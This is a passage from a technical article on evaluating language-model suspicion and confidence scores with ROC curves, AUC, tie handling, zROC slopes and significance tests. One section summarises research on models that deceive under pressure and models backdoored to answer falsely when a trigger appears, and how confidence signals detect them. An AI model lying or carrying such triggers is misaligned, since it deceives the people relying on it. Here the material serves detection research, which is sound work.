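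Token use grows almost in proportion to the number of runs. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that, counting input and output, four yes-or-no-style runs used 4.0 times as many tokens as a single label, and four confidence ratings used 6.8 times as many. With reasoning, the figures were closer, at 4.1 and 4.9, because the reasoning made up most of the output in both cases. Ten runs on a case file of 20,000 tokens, each with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, use 220,000 tokens. A caseload of 500 such files would take 110 million.

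Yagubyan suggests saving money by running every case 5 to 10 times and adding runs only where the verdicts are split. This suits a tester who wants reliable verdicts. But an investigator who can open only a few files needs the extra runs for the files with unanimous "yes" verdicts, which are tied at the top of the list after the first runs.

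## When AUC values can be compared

In the running example, the AUC is 0.826 for the token score, 0.78 for ten repeated runs and 0.63 for a single run, although all three use the same evidence. A higher AUC therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method reads the files better, because ties, run-to-run noise and the way software draws the curve can each change the AUC.

### Four ways for two scores to differ

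When two methods score the same files, one method's scores may be a strictly increasing function of the other's, as when someone converts log-odds to probabilities. They may be a coarser version of the other's scores, such as a five-point rating of the same evidence, or they may be the other's scores plus random noise. The two methods may also consistently rank the files differently because they respond to different features of the files. The table applies each change to the running example.

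| Change to the score | Example | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | The evidence itself | 0.826 |
| Increasing transformation | Log-odds converted to probabilities | 0.826 |
| Coarsening | Five ratings, with boundaries at 0, 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 | 0.812 |
| Coarsening | A yes-or-no verdict, with the criterion at 0.75 | 0.750 |
| Noise | Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.759 |
| Different ordering | 1.5 added to every file that mentions a relative | 0.780 |

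Noise adds 1 to the variance of each file's score, so the difference between a guilty file's score and an innocent file's score has a variance of 2.5625 + 2 = 4.5625. Its standard deviation is 2.136, and the AUC falls to Φ(1.5/2.136) = 0.759.

The last row assumes that half the guilty files and half the innocent ones mention a relative. In half of all comparisons, both files mention one or neither does, and the guilty file still scores higher 82.6% of the time. In a quarter, only the guilty file gets the bonus, which raises its chance of scoring higher to 97.0%. In the remaining quarter, only the innocent file gets it, and the chance drops to 50%. The weighted average is 78.0%.

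Only an increasing transformation of the scores guarantees the same AUC. Ranking the files in a different order can raise the AUC, lower it or leave it unchanged, so two methods with equal AUCs may still send different files to the investigator.

The yes-or-no verdict and the noisy score have almost the same AUC, but they need to be improved in different ways. Averaging four noisy scores per file would raise the AUC from 0.759 to 0.804, but asking for the verdict again wouldn't help because it never changes.

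A tester can check whether ties explain a gap in AUC by grouping the finer score's values into as many levels as the other score has, with matching shares of files at each level, and computing its AUC again. If the gap disappears, ties are enough to explain it. Scoring every file a second time with each method shows how noisy the scores are.

### Half credit for ties

When several files share a score, moving the threshold past it flags all of them at once. The ROC curve then jumps from one point to another, and the data don't determine its path in between. *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) gives an example with three positive and three negative items. Moving the threshold first flags one positive item, then two more positives and one negative that share a score, so the curve jumps from F = 0, H = 1/3 to F = 1/3, H = 1. The total area is 7/9 if the curve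 goes across and then up between these points, and 1 if it goes up and then across.

Joining the points with a straight line gives 8/9, halfway between the extremes, and is equivalent to counting each tie as half a win. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) defines the empirical curve with straight lines, and *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes the resulting area as the chance of a correct ranking when ties are broken at random. The area also equals the much older Wilcoxon rank statistic, as *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained for radiologists' ratings.

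The treatment of ties matters more as scores get coarser:

| Score in the running example | Ties count as losses | Ties count as half | Ties count as wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence itself | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| Five ratings | 0.736 | 0.812 | 0.889 |
| Yes or no | 0.561 | 0.750 | 0.938 |

The first column gives the area under a staircase curve, where the hit rate stays flat until the next available threshold. Two papers that treat ties differently can therefore report areas that differ by almost 0.2 for the same yes-or-no verdicts.

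Half credit for ties is the fairest of these conventions, but it can hide the lack of a usable threshold. A point on a straight segment of the ROC curve represents opening a random share of the tied files. With five ratings, an investigator who can accept only 1% false alarms would have to open a random 82% of the files rated 5, and would catch 22% of the wrongdoing. With a yes-or-no verdict, they would open a random 4.4% of the flagged files and catch 3.2%. A threshold on the underlying evidence would catch 25% at the same false-alarm rate. The straight line makes the AUC of a yes-or-no score look respectable because most of the area under it lies at false-alarm rates that no investigator would accept.

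### Fitted curves

Instead of joining the points, a researcher can fit a smooth curve to them, usually the one that two normal distributions would produce. In the running example, the four points from the five-point rating lie exactly on the line z(H) = 1.2 + 0.8 z(F), and the area under the corresponding curve is

Φ(1.2/√(1 + 0.8²)) = 0.826.

The fit recovers everything that coarsening took away, provided that the evidence really is normal. It doesn't give the investigator any new thresholds.

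A single point isn't enough to fit both the intercept and the slope, so a researcher with only yes-or-no verdicts has to assume a slope, typically 1. The area under the fitted curve is then Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.830 for model A and 0.856 for model B. With straight lines, the areas are 0.750 and 0.717. Model B therefore looks better with the fitted curve but worse with straight lines, although the models differ only in caution. A fitted area isn't comparable with one from straight lines, and neither is a sound basis for comparing models when each has only one point.

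### A baseline above 0.5

Some scores combine a yes-or-no verdict with a measure of confidence. If every "yes" ranks above every "no", the ROC curve must pass through the point set by the verdicts' hit rate and false-alarm rate. With model A's verdicts, a score with random confidence values would still have an AUC of 0.750.

*Assessing recognition memory using confidence ratings and response times* describes the same problem in experiments on people. Areas under the curve based on participants' confidence correlated at 0.93 with areas based on how quickly they answered. According to the study, this figure is inflated because both curves had to pass through the point set by the participants' yes-or-no answers. Two ways of asking a model for its confidence could likewise have AUCs of 0.79 and 0.80 mostly because they share verdicts. The confidence adds the amount by which each AUC exceeds 0.750,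 the AUC from the verdicts alone.

### Six confidence scores on four classification tasks

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared several of these methods directly. Qwen3-32B labelled 872 film reviews as positive or negative, rated another 2,210 on five levels, judged how well 8,604 Amazon products matched a search, and sorted 6,000 Yahoo questions by topic. The scores measured its confidence in each label:

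- *four-run sampling*, the share of four runs that gave the most common label
- *token probability*, the probability of the label
- *single rating*, a stated confidence from 0 to 100
- *top-2 rating*, for which the model named its two likeliest labels with a confidence for each, and the first confidence counted
- *mean of four ratings*, from four runs
- *digit-weighted rating*, a single rating weighted by the token probabilities of its digits.

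Besides the AUC, they computed the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. This curve shows how accurate the remaining labels are as the user discards more and more of the least confident ones. The figures are averages over the four tasks:

| Score | AUC | Accuracy-rejection area, straight lines | Accuracy-rejection area, steps | Share of scores at the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
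| Four-run sampling | 0.573 | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Token probability | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |
| Single rating | 0.661 | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Digit-weighted rating | 0.670 | not given | 0.736 | 1% |
| Mean of four ratings | 0.678 | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Top-2 rating | 0.689 | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |

Coarseness can't explain the order of the AUC values, because the token probability had almost no ties and still did worse than the single rating, which had many. The two must order the cases differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interface returned no token probabilities, but the four methods that could still be used came out in the same order, with AUCs from 0.579 for sampling to 0.710 for the top-2 rating. Letting Qwen reason first raised the AUC for sampling to 0.622 and lowered the AUC for the token probability to 0.529, hardly better than chance.

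Differences of one or two hundredths in the table deserve little weight because they could be noise. Random confidence scores should have an AUC of 0.5, but they averaged 0.482 in the same test.

The AUCs are also type-2 values, so their labels depend on which answers the model got right, and those could change between methods because the prompts differed. Kim and Kang avoided this by keeping the answers fixed, but which method did better still often depended on the preceding text. In a test on wrongdoing, the labels depend only on the truth about each file, so the same files count as guilty or innocent for every method.

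### Why the ranking reversed

When Merdjanovska and colleagues drew the accuracy-rejection curve with steps instead of straight lines, four-run sampling fell from first place to last. An invented example with two levels of agreement comes close to their numbers. The four runs agree on 80% of the cases, and 69% of those labels are correct. On the other 20%, 49% are correct, so overall accuracy is 65%.

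Discarding the cases on which the runs disagreed raises the accuracy from 65% to 69%. The remaining cases all have the same score, so no further threshold can separate them. By convention, the accuracy is 100% once the user has discarded every case, so a curve drawn with straight lines climbs from 69% to 100%, and the area under it is 0.810. A curve drawn in steps stays at 69% instead, and the area under it is 0.682.

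The straight line is wrong here because randomly discarding half of the tied labels leaves their expected accuracy at 69%, so the climb towards 100% comes only from the drawing method. Straight segments are valid on ROC curves, however, because choosing at random among tied files lowers H and F in proportion, which lets an investigator reach any point on the segment.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also state that steps are the default for the area under the ROC curve. That appears to be a mistake, at least for scikit-learn, the software library they discuss. In Debian's *_ranking.py*, scikit-learn's ROC function passes its points to a general area function that uses the trapezoidal rule, which joins points with straight lines. Their results are also consistent with the trapezoidal rule. In the invented example, the sampling score has an AUC of 0.570 if ties get half credit, close to the published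 0.573, but only 0.25 if ties count as losses.

They are right about the precision-recall curve, since the average-precision function in scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking* uses steps for it. The mistake doesn't affect their reversal, which concerns the accuracy-rejection curve.

Tied ratings can force a user to discard more labels than necessary. On the positive-or-negative reviews, Qwen used only eight different values, and more than half of its ratings were 95. Discarding 23.6% of the labels left an accuracy of 97.9%. To reach 98%, the user had to move to the next threshold, which discarded 39.7%. With the digit-weighted rating, discarding 28.1% was enough to reach 98%.

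The digit-weighted rating is an approximation, as the paper acknowledges, and it can add its own noise near multiples of ten. It averages the tens digit and the units digit separately, but the units digit depends on which tens digit the model has just written. Suppose a model gives 89 and 90 equal probability. The average tens digit is 8.5, which contributes 85 to the score. If the model then writes 90, the units digit adds 0 and the score is 85. If it writes 89, the units digit adds 9 and the score is 94. The true average is 89.5 in both cases.

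### Deceptive answers

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) studied lying by language models, which is closer to wrongdoing. They gave models scenarios in which incentives or outside pressure might lead them to deceive someone. After answering, each model rated its *belief* (how likely its answer was to be true) and its *commitment* (how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged), choosing from ten categories for each. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, judged from the reasoning and answer whether the response was deceptive, and its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators.

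Low confidence then served as a sign of deception. The table gives AUCs for responses written without any instruction to lie, on two sets of scenarios, DeceptionBench and MASK. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when it is shown its answer again in a fresh context and asked whether the answer is correct.

| Sign of deception | Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | Qwen3-32B, MASK | GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK |
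|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rated belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Low P(True) | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Low rated commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 |
| Low average token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |

The belief rating has only ten levels, but it did better than the continuous P(True) in all four columns, though only barely for Qwen on MASK. What the prompt asked about also mattered, since belief ratings separated the responses far better than commitment ratings on the same kind of scale.

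The ranking of methods didn't hold in every test. For GPT-OSS-20B on DeceptionBench, average token probability had an AUC of 0.754 and belief had 0.600, though the result is based on about 30 deceptive responses. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever a harmless trigger appeared. For a Gemma model triggered by a morning timestamp, token probability separated false answers from correct ones better than belief did (0.98 against 0.81). For a Qwen model triggered by an informal greeting, belief did better (0.85 against 0.70). When the trigger for that Qwen model was a woman's name, neither method beat chance, and the model assigned its false answers almost as high a probability of being true as its correct ones.

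The same paper shows how pooling can distort an AUC. When it combined all the prompts, including those that told the model to give a false answer, commitment's AUC for Qwen on DeceptionBench rose from 0.732 to 0.793. Part of that pooled AUC came from recognizing which prompt had produced the response. Pooling can also lower an AUC. Belief's AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.797 for Qwen on MASK, and token probability's fell from 0.737 to 0.512 for GLM. A set of wrongdoing files has the same weakness if most of the guilty files come from court records and most of the innocent ones from a company archive, because a score that only reflected the source could still have a high AUC.

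These results apply only partly to suspicion scores. The models were assessing their own answers, whereas a suspicion score judges someone else's conduct. The two scores also covered slightly different sets of responses. For Qwen on DeceptionBench, 246 responses had a usable belief rating and 279 had a P(True). A fair comparison needs both scores for every file, or a rule chosen in advance for handling files where one is missing.

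### What radiologists' scales suggest

Radiologists have long argued over whether to use coarse or fine rating scales. A textbook chapter, *Chapter 4 Ratings Paradigm*, still presents the choice between ratings from 1 to 6 and ratings from 0 to 100 as a controversy. The usual worry about short scales is that readers don't use them evenly. Dawood, Todd-Pokropek and colleagues (1990) reported in *Optimal use of rating scales in ROC analysis* that many readers put most images into the two extreme categories of a five-point scale, and that letting them pick a point on a continuous line with a mouse helped with the analysis.

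The choice of rating scale has often had only a small effect on the measured area. In *Effects of the continuous and discrete confidence rating scales* (2005), Hadjiiski, Chan and colleagues used ten readers' ratings of 253 pairs of mammograms, 138 of which showed malignant masses. They compared four rating scales and found that the choice had minimal effect on the partial area, which covers only part of the ROC curve. A later simulation study, *Quasi-Continuous and Discrete Confidence Rating Scales for Observer Performance Studies*, notes that Rockette, Gur and Metz found no difference in area between discrete and continuous ratings in 1992.

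Areas in this field usually come from fitted curves, which helps to explain the agreement. As in the running example, a fit can make up for lost categories if the remaining points are well spread. A language model that rates most files 95 gives the fit little information, so the radiologists' result is weaker support for coarse ratings from language models. Finer scales can also add information. Radiologists who switched from a five-point scale to a 101-point one have been found to break most of their ties in the right direction.

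*Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, which concerns colon scans, raises a different objection. If readers' confidence scores are unrelated to the categories they use in practice, the curve consists of thresholds at which nobody makes decisions. An AUC from suspicion scores has the same problem when the investigator's real choices are to open a file, ask for more documents or do nothing. It would help to ask the model about those choices as well and mark the resulting hit and false-alarm rates on the curve.

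### Pooled AUC and matched pairs

A test set of 200 matched pairs gives 40,000 comparisons between a guilty and an innocent file, but only 200 of them are between files from the same pair. The pooled AUC counts all 40,000, so it can differ widely from the share of pairs in which the guilty file gets the higher score.

Suppose part of the evidence in the running example comes from the topic. Files about payments to relatives score high whether or not anyone hid them, and files about software licences score low. Let this shared part have a variance of 0.5, without changing the overall spread of either kind of file. The pooled AUC is still 0.826. But when the score of one twin is subtracted from that of the other, the topic cancels, and the variance of the difference falls from 2.5625 to 1.5625. The guilty twin scores higher with probability

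Φ(1.5/1.25) = Φ(1.2) = 0.885.

The pooled AUC can also be the higher of the two. A model that always scored the concealed version slightly below the approved one would get every pair wrong, but its pooled AUC could still be close to 0.5, because nearly all the other comparisons would depend on differences between topics.

An investigator who applies one threshold to a mixed caseload needs the pooled AUC, while a researcher who wants to know whether the model detects concealment needs the results for the pairs.

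Ordering a pair correctly is easier than giving the twins different verdicts. In the example, 88.5% of pairs are in the right order, but a criterion of 0.75 flags the guilty twin and clears the innocent one in only 52% of them. In the other correctly ordered pairs, both twins' scores fall on the same side of the criterion.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured verdicts on pairs of this kind. They made small edits to scientific claims, some of which made a claim go further than its evidence, such as by removing a hedge, while others changed only the wording or format. Three human annotators decided which edits had changed the claim's strength or scope. Seven judge models then graded the claims, and the researchers applied their own cutoffs to the grades. At cutoffs where about 95% of the harmless edits left the verdict the same, only 32% of the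 edits that mattered changed it. The judges may have ordered many more of those pairs correctly but given both claims grades on the same side of the cutoff.

Showing the model both twins at once would be yet another task. In *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997), observers who saw a compressed and an uncompressed image side by side picked the uncompressed one as better 66.8% of the time. Separate ratings were significantly worse at detecting such small differences. A side-by-side test of the sister's contracts would probably also make detection easier, and so overstate how well the model would do in a real investigation, because an investigator never receives the innocent twin for comparison.

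Within-pair results need a baseline too. Asad and colleagues looked for a pattern in two models' internal activations that distinguished deceptive from honest responses. While the models were writing, the pattern was stronger for the deceptive response in 66% to 69% of matched pairs. A coin toss would give 50%, but 5% of randomly chosen patterns exceeded 73% for one model and 82% for the other. One likely reason is that the activations largely reflected response length.

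The director's contract has the same weakness. The approved version is probably longer, because it contains board minutes and a disclosure that the concealed version lacks. A score that rated shorter files as more suspicious, regardless of content, could order nearly every such pair correctly. A tester should calculate the fraction of pairs that file length alone would order correctly, and pad the concealed versions with irrelevant minutes if that fraction is far from half.

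### Testing the difference between two AUCs

Two methods that score the same files make many of the same mistakes, and a test should account for this to estimate the difference between their AUCs more precisely. In the running example, the evidence itself has an AUC of 0.826 and its noisy version has 0.759, a difference of 0.067. With 200 guilty and 200 innocent files, the standard error of that difference would be 0.031 if each method scored a separate set, giving a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.13. If both methods score the same files, the standard error is 0.017 and the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.10.

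For the same reason, overlapping intervals around two separate AUCs don't show that the methods are equally good. Asad and colleagues give overlapping intervals for GLM on DeceptionBench, 0.65 to 0.78 for belief and 0.58 to 0.71 for P(True), but only an interval for the difference between the two AUCs could show whether the methods differ.

The standard test, published by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson in 1988, works file by file. For each guilty file, compute the share of innocent files that it outscores. For each innocent file, compute the share of guilty files that outscore it. Ties count as half, and the average of either set of shares is the AUC. Do this for both methods and subtract, which leaves one difference for every file. If u stands for the differences of the guilty files and v for those of the innocent ones, the variance of the difference between the AUCs is approximately

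var(u)/m + var(v)/n,

with m guilty and n innocent files.

This formula assumes that the guilty and innocent files are independent, but matched twins share a company, a contract and most of their text. With n pairs, the tester can instead add the two differences within each pair and use var(u + v)/n. In the example with shared topics, this correction lowers the standard error of a single AUC from 0.020 to 0.017. It barely changes the comparison between the two methods there, though it could affect other scores more.

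A bootstrap gives the same protection without a formula. The tester draws 200 pairs at random from the 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn pair includes both twins and both methods' scores for them. The tester computes the two AUCs, records the difference and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Chen and colleagues resampled their original claims so that edits of the same claim stayed together. Similarly, a tester who has written several pairs about the same company should draw whole companies instead of individual pairs.

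The bootstrap also works for the share of pairs in the right order and for the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, but the hit rate will be imprecise. With 200 innocent files, a false-alarm rate of 1% means two files, and replacing either one can change the threshold a lot. A tester who cares about low false-alarm rates needs many more innocent files than guilty ones, which matched pairs alone can't provide.

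These intervals show how the difference might change with new files and the same prompt wording. They don't account for the choice of prompt, and in Laubrock's pilot the AUC also changed with the wording.

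## What the zROC slope shows and how far it depends on the measurement

The zROC slope describes the shape of an ROC curve, which the AUC doesn't capture. Some changes to a score lower its AUC without affecting the slope, but noise, wrong labels and the fitting method can all affect it.

### From two normal distributions to a straight line

Let the evidence for benign files be normal with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and the evidence for wrongdoing files normal with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁. At a threshold t,

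z(F) = (m₀ − t)/s₀ and z(H) = (m₁ − t)/s₁.

The formula for z(F) gives t = m₀ − s₀ × z(F). Putting that into the formula for z(H) removes the threshold:

z(H) = (m₁ − m₀)/s₁ + (s₀/s₁) × z(F).

The zROC is a straight line with slope s₀/s₁. The slope is below 1 when the evidence for wrongdoing varies more than the evidence for innocence, and above 1 when it varies less.

A signal that varies in strength can produce a slope below 1. *Imagery*, a paper on how mental images interfere with perception, derives the slope by adding the variance of the signal to the variance of the noise. In the running example, each guilty file might have the evidence of an innocent file plus an incriminating amount with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.75. The total variance for guilty files is then 1 + 0.5625 = 1.5625, so their standard deviation is 1.25 and the slope is 1/1.25 = 0.80. If the incriminating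 amount were the same in every guilty file, the slope would be 1. A slope above 1 needs a different explanation, such as guilty files that all follow one scheme while the innocent ones range from taxi receipts to court settlements.

These three models all have an AUC of 0.826:

| Slope | Evidence that varies more | Wrongdoing caught when 1% of innocent files are flagged | Innocent files flagged when 99% of wrongdoing is caught |
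|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | wrongdoing | 25% | 92% |
| 1.00 | neither | 16% | 84% |
| 1.25 | innocence | 8% | 75% |

An investigator with little time would want the model with a slope of 0.80, while one who must miss almost nothing would want the model with a slope of 1.25, although all three models do this poorly.

The slope also depends on which kind of case counts as the signal. If a tester treats innocence as the signal and reverses the scores, a slope of 0.80 becomes 1/0.80 = 1.25. But asking the opposite question might not give the exact reciprocal. In the memory experiment of *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?*, the average slope was 0.86 in the usual task and 1.07 when people had to detect new items instead, whereas the reciprocal of 0.86 is 1.16. A model asked "Is this file innocent?" could likewise use the evidence differently from one asked about wrongdoing.

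### Fitting the line

The quickest way to estimate the slope is to take the z-scores of the hit and false-alarm rates at each boundary between ratings and fit a line to the resulting points with ordinary regression. *Forgetting in visual working memory* did this with people's ratings, after checking by eye that the points lay roughly on a line.

Regression gives every point the same weight, although some are much noisier than others. With 200 innocent files, the standard error of z(F) is about 0.09 when half of them are flagged and 0.25 when 1.2% are. Regression also leaves out the error in z(F) and the overlap between neighbouring points, which share most of their files.

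Maximum likelihood uses the counts themselves. Fix the benign evidence at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation for wrongdoing. If rating k covers the evidence between boundaries t₍ₖ₋₁₎ and tₖ, the model predicts that it will go to these shares of the innocent and guilty files:

P₀(k) = Φ(tₖ) − Φ(t₍ₖ₋₁₎)

P₁(k) = Φ((tₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((t₍ₖ₋₁₎ − μ)/σ).

A computer then searches for the μ, σ and boundaries that maximize

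Σ [bₖ ln P₀(k) + wₖ ln P₁(k)],

where bₖ and wₖ are the numbers of innocent and guilty files with rating k. The slope is 1/σ.

A five-point scale has four boundaries, so the model has six unknowns. The data provide eight independent counts, four for each kind of file, leaving two to test whether the model fits. A three-point scale has four unknowns and four counts, so the line passes exactly through both points whether or not the evidence is normally distributed.

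A zROC that is straight over most of its range can still curve at low false-alarm rates. *Imagery* re-examined an experiment by Segal and Fusella whose zROCs were quite straight above a false-alarm rate of 2% but strongly curved between 0.5% and 2%. An investigator who can accept only 1% false alarms would be working in the curved part.

Estimating a slope precisely also takes a lot of data. Even if a tester could measure normally distributed evidence without dividing it into ratings, 200 guilty and 200 innocent files would give a 95% interval of about 0.70 to 0.92 around a slope of 0.80. With 50 of each, the interval would run from 0.60 to 1.06, which includes the slope of 1 that equal spreads would produce. Real experiments show the same difficulty. In *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*, the average slope in one condition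 was 0.87, clearly below 1, but a model with unequal spreads fitted significantly better than one with equal spreads for only 17 of the 35 people.

### Rates of 0 and 1

As with d′, a regression needs adjusted counts when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. *Failure to Affect Decision Criteria During Recognition Memory* added half a case only in the three instances where someone made no false alarms. The log-linear correction adjusts every rate in the same way, replacing k/n with (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), which is equivalent to adding the half cases that Landy recommends.

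Either correction makes the z-score finite, but its value then depends on the number of files. If a threshold flags none of 200 innocent files, the log-linear correction gives z(F) = −2.81. With 2,000 files it gives −3.48.

This can change the slope a great deal. In the running example with 200 files of each kind, a regression through the usual four points gives a slope of 0.82 after the correction. Adding a very strict threshold at 4, which flags about five guilty files and no innocent ones, raises the slope to 1.04, because the correction puts z(F) at −2.81 when its true value is −4. Adding a very lenient threshold at −2.5 instead, which flags all 200 guilty files and 199 of the innocent ones, lowers the slope to 0.73.

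When the zROC line is fitted by regression, one nearly empty category can move the slope from one side of 1 to the other. Maximum likelihood is less vulnerable because a category with few files contributes little to the log-likelihood. A researcher using regression can avoid the problem by choosing boundaries that each have plenty of both kinds of file on either side.

### Coarse scores and noisy scores

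Merging categories removes points from the zROC but doesn't move the remaining points. The five-point rating in the running example therefore keeps the slope of 0.80, even though ties lower its AUC.

Random noise in the scores changes the slope. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 raise the variance of the benign scores from 1 to 2 and that of the wrongdoing scores from 1.5625 to 2.5625, so the slope rises from 0.80 to √(2/2.5625) = 0.88. As the noise grows, it makes up most of the variance in both groups, and the slope approaches 1.

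| Score in the running example | Slope | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence itself | 0.80 | 0.826 |
| Five ratings | 0.80 | 0.812 |
| Mean of four noisy scores | 0.83 | 0.804 |
| One noisy score, error of 1 | 0.88 | 0.759 |
| One noisy score, error of 2 | 0.95 | 0.678 |

A criterion that varies from file to file has the same effect as noise in the evidence, because the verdict depends only on the difference between the evidence and the criterion.

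Sampling frequencies are noisy in a less regular way, since the share of "yes" verdicts varies most for borderline files and hardly at all for clear ones. With ten runs per file and the evidence treated as log-odds, a line through the points for the strictest and most lenient thresholds has a slope of about 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the token score on the same files. The difference comes only from run-to-run noise, but a researcher might conclude that repeated runs make guilty and innocent files more alike in their spread. If more runs were averaged, the slope would fall back towards 0.80.

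Noise can also move the slope away from 1. If it affects only the guilty files, perhaps because they contain contradictory documents that a model reads differently each time, an error of 1 lowers the slope from 0.80 to 0.62.

### Standard deviations of the raw scores

A tempting shortcut is to skip the curve and divide the standard deviation of the benign scores by that of the wrongdoing scores. The answer then depends on the units. Here are the same files from the running example on three scales:

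| Scale | Standard deviation, benign | Standard deviation, wrongdoing | Ratio | zROC slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability | 0.208 | 0.191 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Odds | 2.16 | 19.0 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

Converting log-odds to probabilities squeezes the highest scores together, and most of those belong to guilty files. The innocent files then seem to vary more by comparison, although the ranking of the files hasn't changed.

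In *Latent mnemonic strengths are latent* (2010), Rouder, Pratte and Morey used the same two distributions to make this point about human memory. They were replying to Mickes, Wixted and Wais, who had asked people to rate how sure they were that they had studied a word. On a 20-point scale, the ratings for new words had a standard deviation 0.826 times that for studied words, and the zROC slope was 0.833. Mickes and her colleagues took the agreement as evidence that memory strength varies more for studied words than for new ones.

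Rouder and colleagues objected that the ratio of raw ratings is meaningful only if each step on the scale covers the same amount of evidence, which nobody can check. They also argued that the ratings were too skewed for both the evidence to be normal and the steps to be equal. Wixted and Mickes (2010), in *Useful scientific theories are useful*, answered that the close agreement would be a surprising coincidence if the normal model were badly wrong. Five kinds of distribution fitted the curve reasonably well in their analysis, with ratios from 0.83 for the normal to 0.18 for the lognormal, but only the normal distribution also matched the spread of the raw ratings.

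That is some evidence that the steps in human ratings are roughly equal, but there is little reason to expect the same of a language model's ratings. Wixted and Mickes acknowledge that people favor ratings such as 5, 10 and 15. The models that Dai and Wang tested favored certain numbers much more strongly, with each model relying mostly on three.

The zROC slope doesn't depend on the scores' units, but interpreting it as a ratio of spreads still requires the normal model. *Signal detection theory, the approach of choice* compared that model with one based on Luce's choice theory. The two models fitted people's confidence ratings about equally well, but the choice model came closer to equal variances. Even without the normal assumption, the slope shows where on the curve a score performs best, which is what an investigator needs to know.

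### The human benchmark of 0.80

The value of 0.80 comes from recognition-memory experiments like the one on studied words. Two large meta-analyses cited by Rouder and colleagues found ratios around 0.8, which under the normal model means that the standard deviation of the evidence is about 25% larger for studied items than for new ones. Averaging over different people and words doesn't seem to cause this asymmetry, since Pratte, Rouder and Morey (2010) still found it after separating out those effects.

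Psychologists disagree about what causes it. The encoding-variability hypothesis is that studying a list strengthens some words more than others. If so, conditions that make study more uneven should increase the spread, as Spanton and Berry (2020) point out in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*. A rival account holds that people sometimes recollect the moment of study, which gives them much stronger evidence than a sense of familiarity does. Dobbins (2023), in *Recognition Receiver Operating Characteristic Asymmetry*, describes the disagreement as being about whether studied items provide noisier evidence or more useful information.

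Experiments haven't settled the question. *Does variability in recognition memory scale with mean memory strength* reports an experiment in which people studied words either for 2.5 seconds each or for a mixture of 1 and 4 seconds. The mixture didn't increase the estimated spread of memory strength, which seemed to favor recollection. Critics replied that mixing two fixed durations produces two overlapping groups of memories instead of the single wider normal distribution that the hypothesis assumes. *Three tests and three corrections* (Jang, Mickes and Wixted, 2012) is one of the papers that challenged the case for recollection. Ashby (2024) notes that the competing models predict such similar ROC curves that researchers have struggled to tell the models apart.

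The same ambiguity would affect suspicion scores. Imagine that guilty and innocent files have equally spread evidence, with means 1.1 apart, but that in 20% of guilty files the model finds a decisive document and gives the file a score above every threshold. At the four usual false-alarm rates, this model and the running example have these hit rates:

| F | H in the running example | H with decisive documents |
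|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.885 | 0.891 |
| 0.227 | 0.726 | 0.709 |
| 0.067 | 0.500 | 0.476 |
| 0.012 | 0.274 | 0.300 |

A regression through the decisive-document points has a slope of 0.78. The largest difference in hit rates is 0.026, which is smaller than the standard error of 0.035 that a single hit rate can have with 200 guilty files. A tester therefore couldn't tell from the curve which account was right. Reading the highest-scoring files would be more informative.

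Human judgments don't always give a slope of 0.80 either. The median slope was 0.86 in a visual detection experiment in *Stage 2 Registered Report*. In *Change detection and repetition detection reflect functionally distinct forms*, one group of people had an average slope of 0.85 when recognizing items and 1.81 in another test of visual memory. Individuals also differ. In one experiment in *Greater target or lure variability?*, the slopes for words averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.52. A language model with a slope of 0.80 therefore doesn't necessarily weigh evidence as people do.

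### One set of answers, two sets of slopes

Cacioli has fitted zROC slopes to language models in two papers. In the first, three small open models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the base version of Llama-3-8B) answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at each of seven temperatures, giving 168,000 answers. Each answer's score was the average log-probability of its tokens, and an automatic grader compared the answer with a list of accepted ones. The later paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reused these answers and added a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

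These slopes show how much the same kind of measurement can change with the analysis, but because they are type-2 slopes, they don't indicate whether evidence of wrongdoing varies more than evidence of innocence.

The original analysis divided the scores into 20 bins of equal width. The later one used eight bins with equal numbers of answers, and its latest version also corrected the grading. The table combines the published results for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1. Cacioli didn't make this comparison, and the two analyses differed in more than their bins.

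| Analysis | Llama-3-Instruct | Mistral | Llama-3-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, 20 bins, regression | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Slope, 20 bins, maximum likelihood | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.17 |
| Slope, 8 bins, regression | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.18 |
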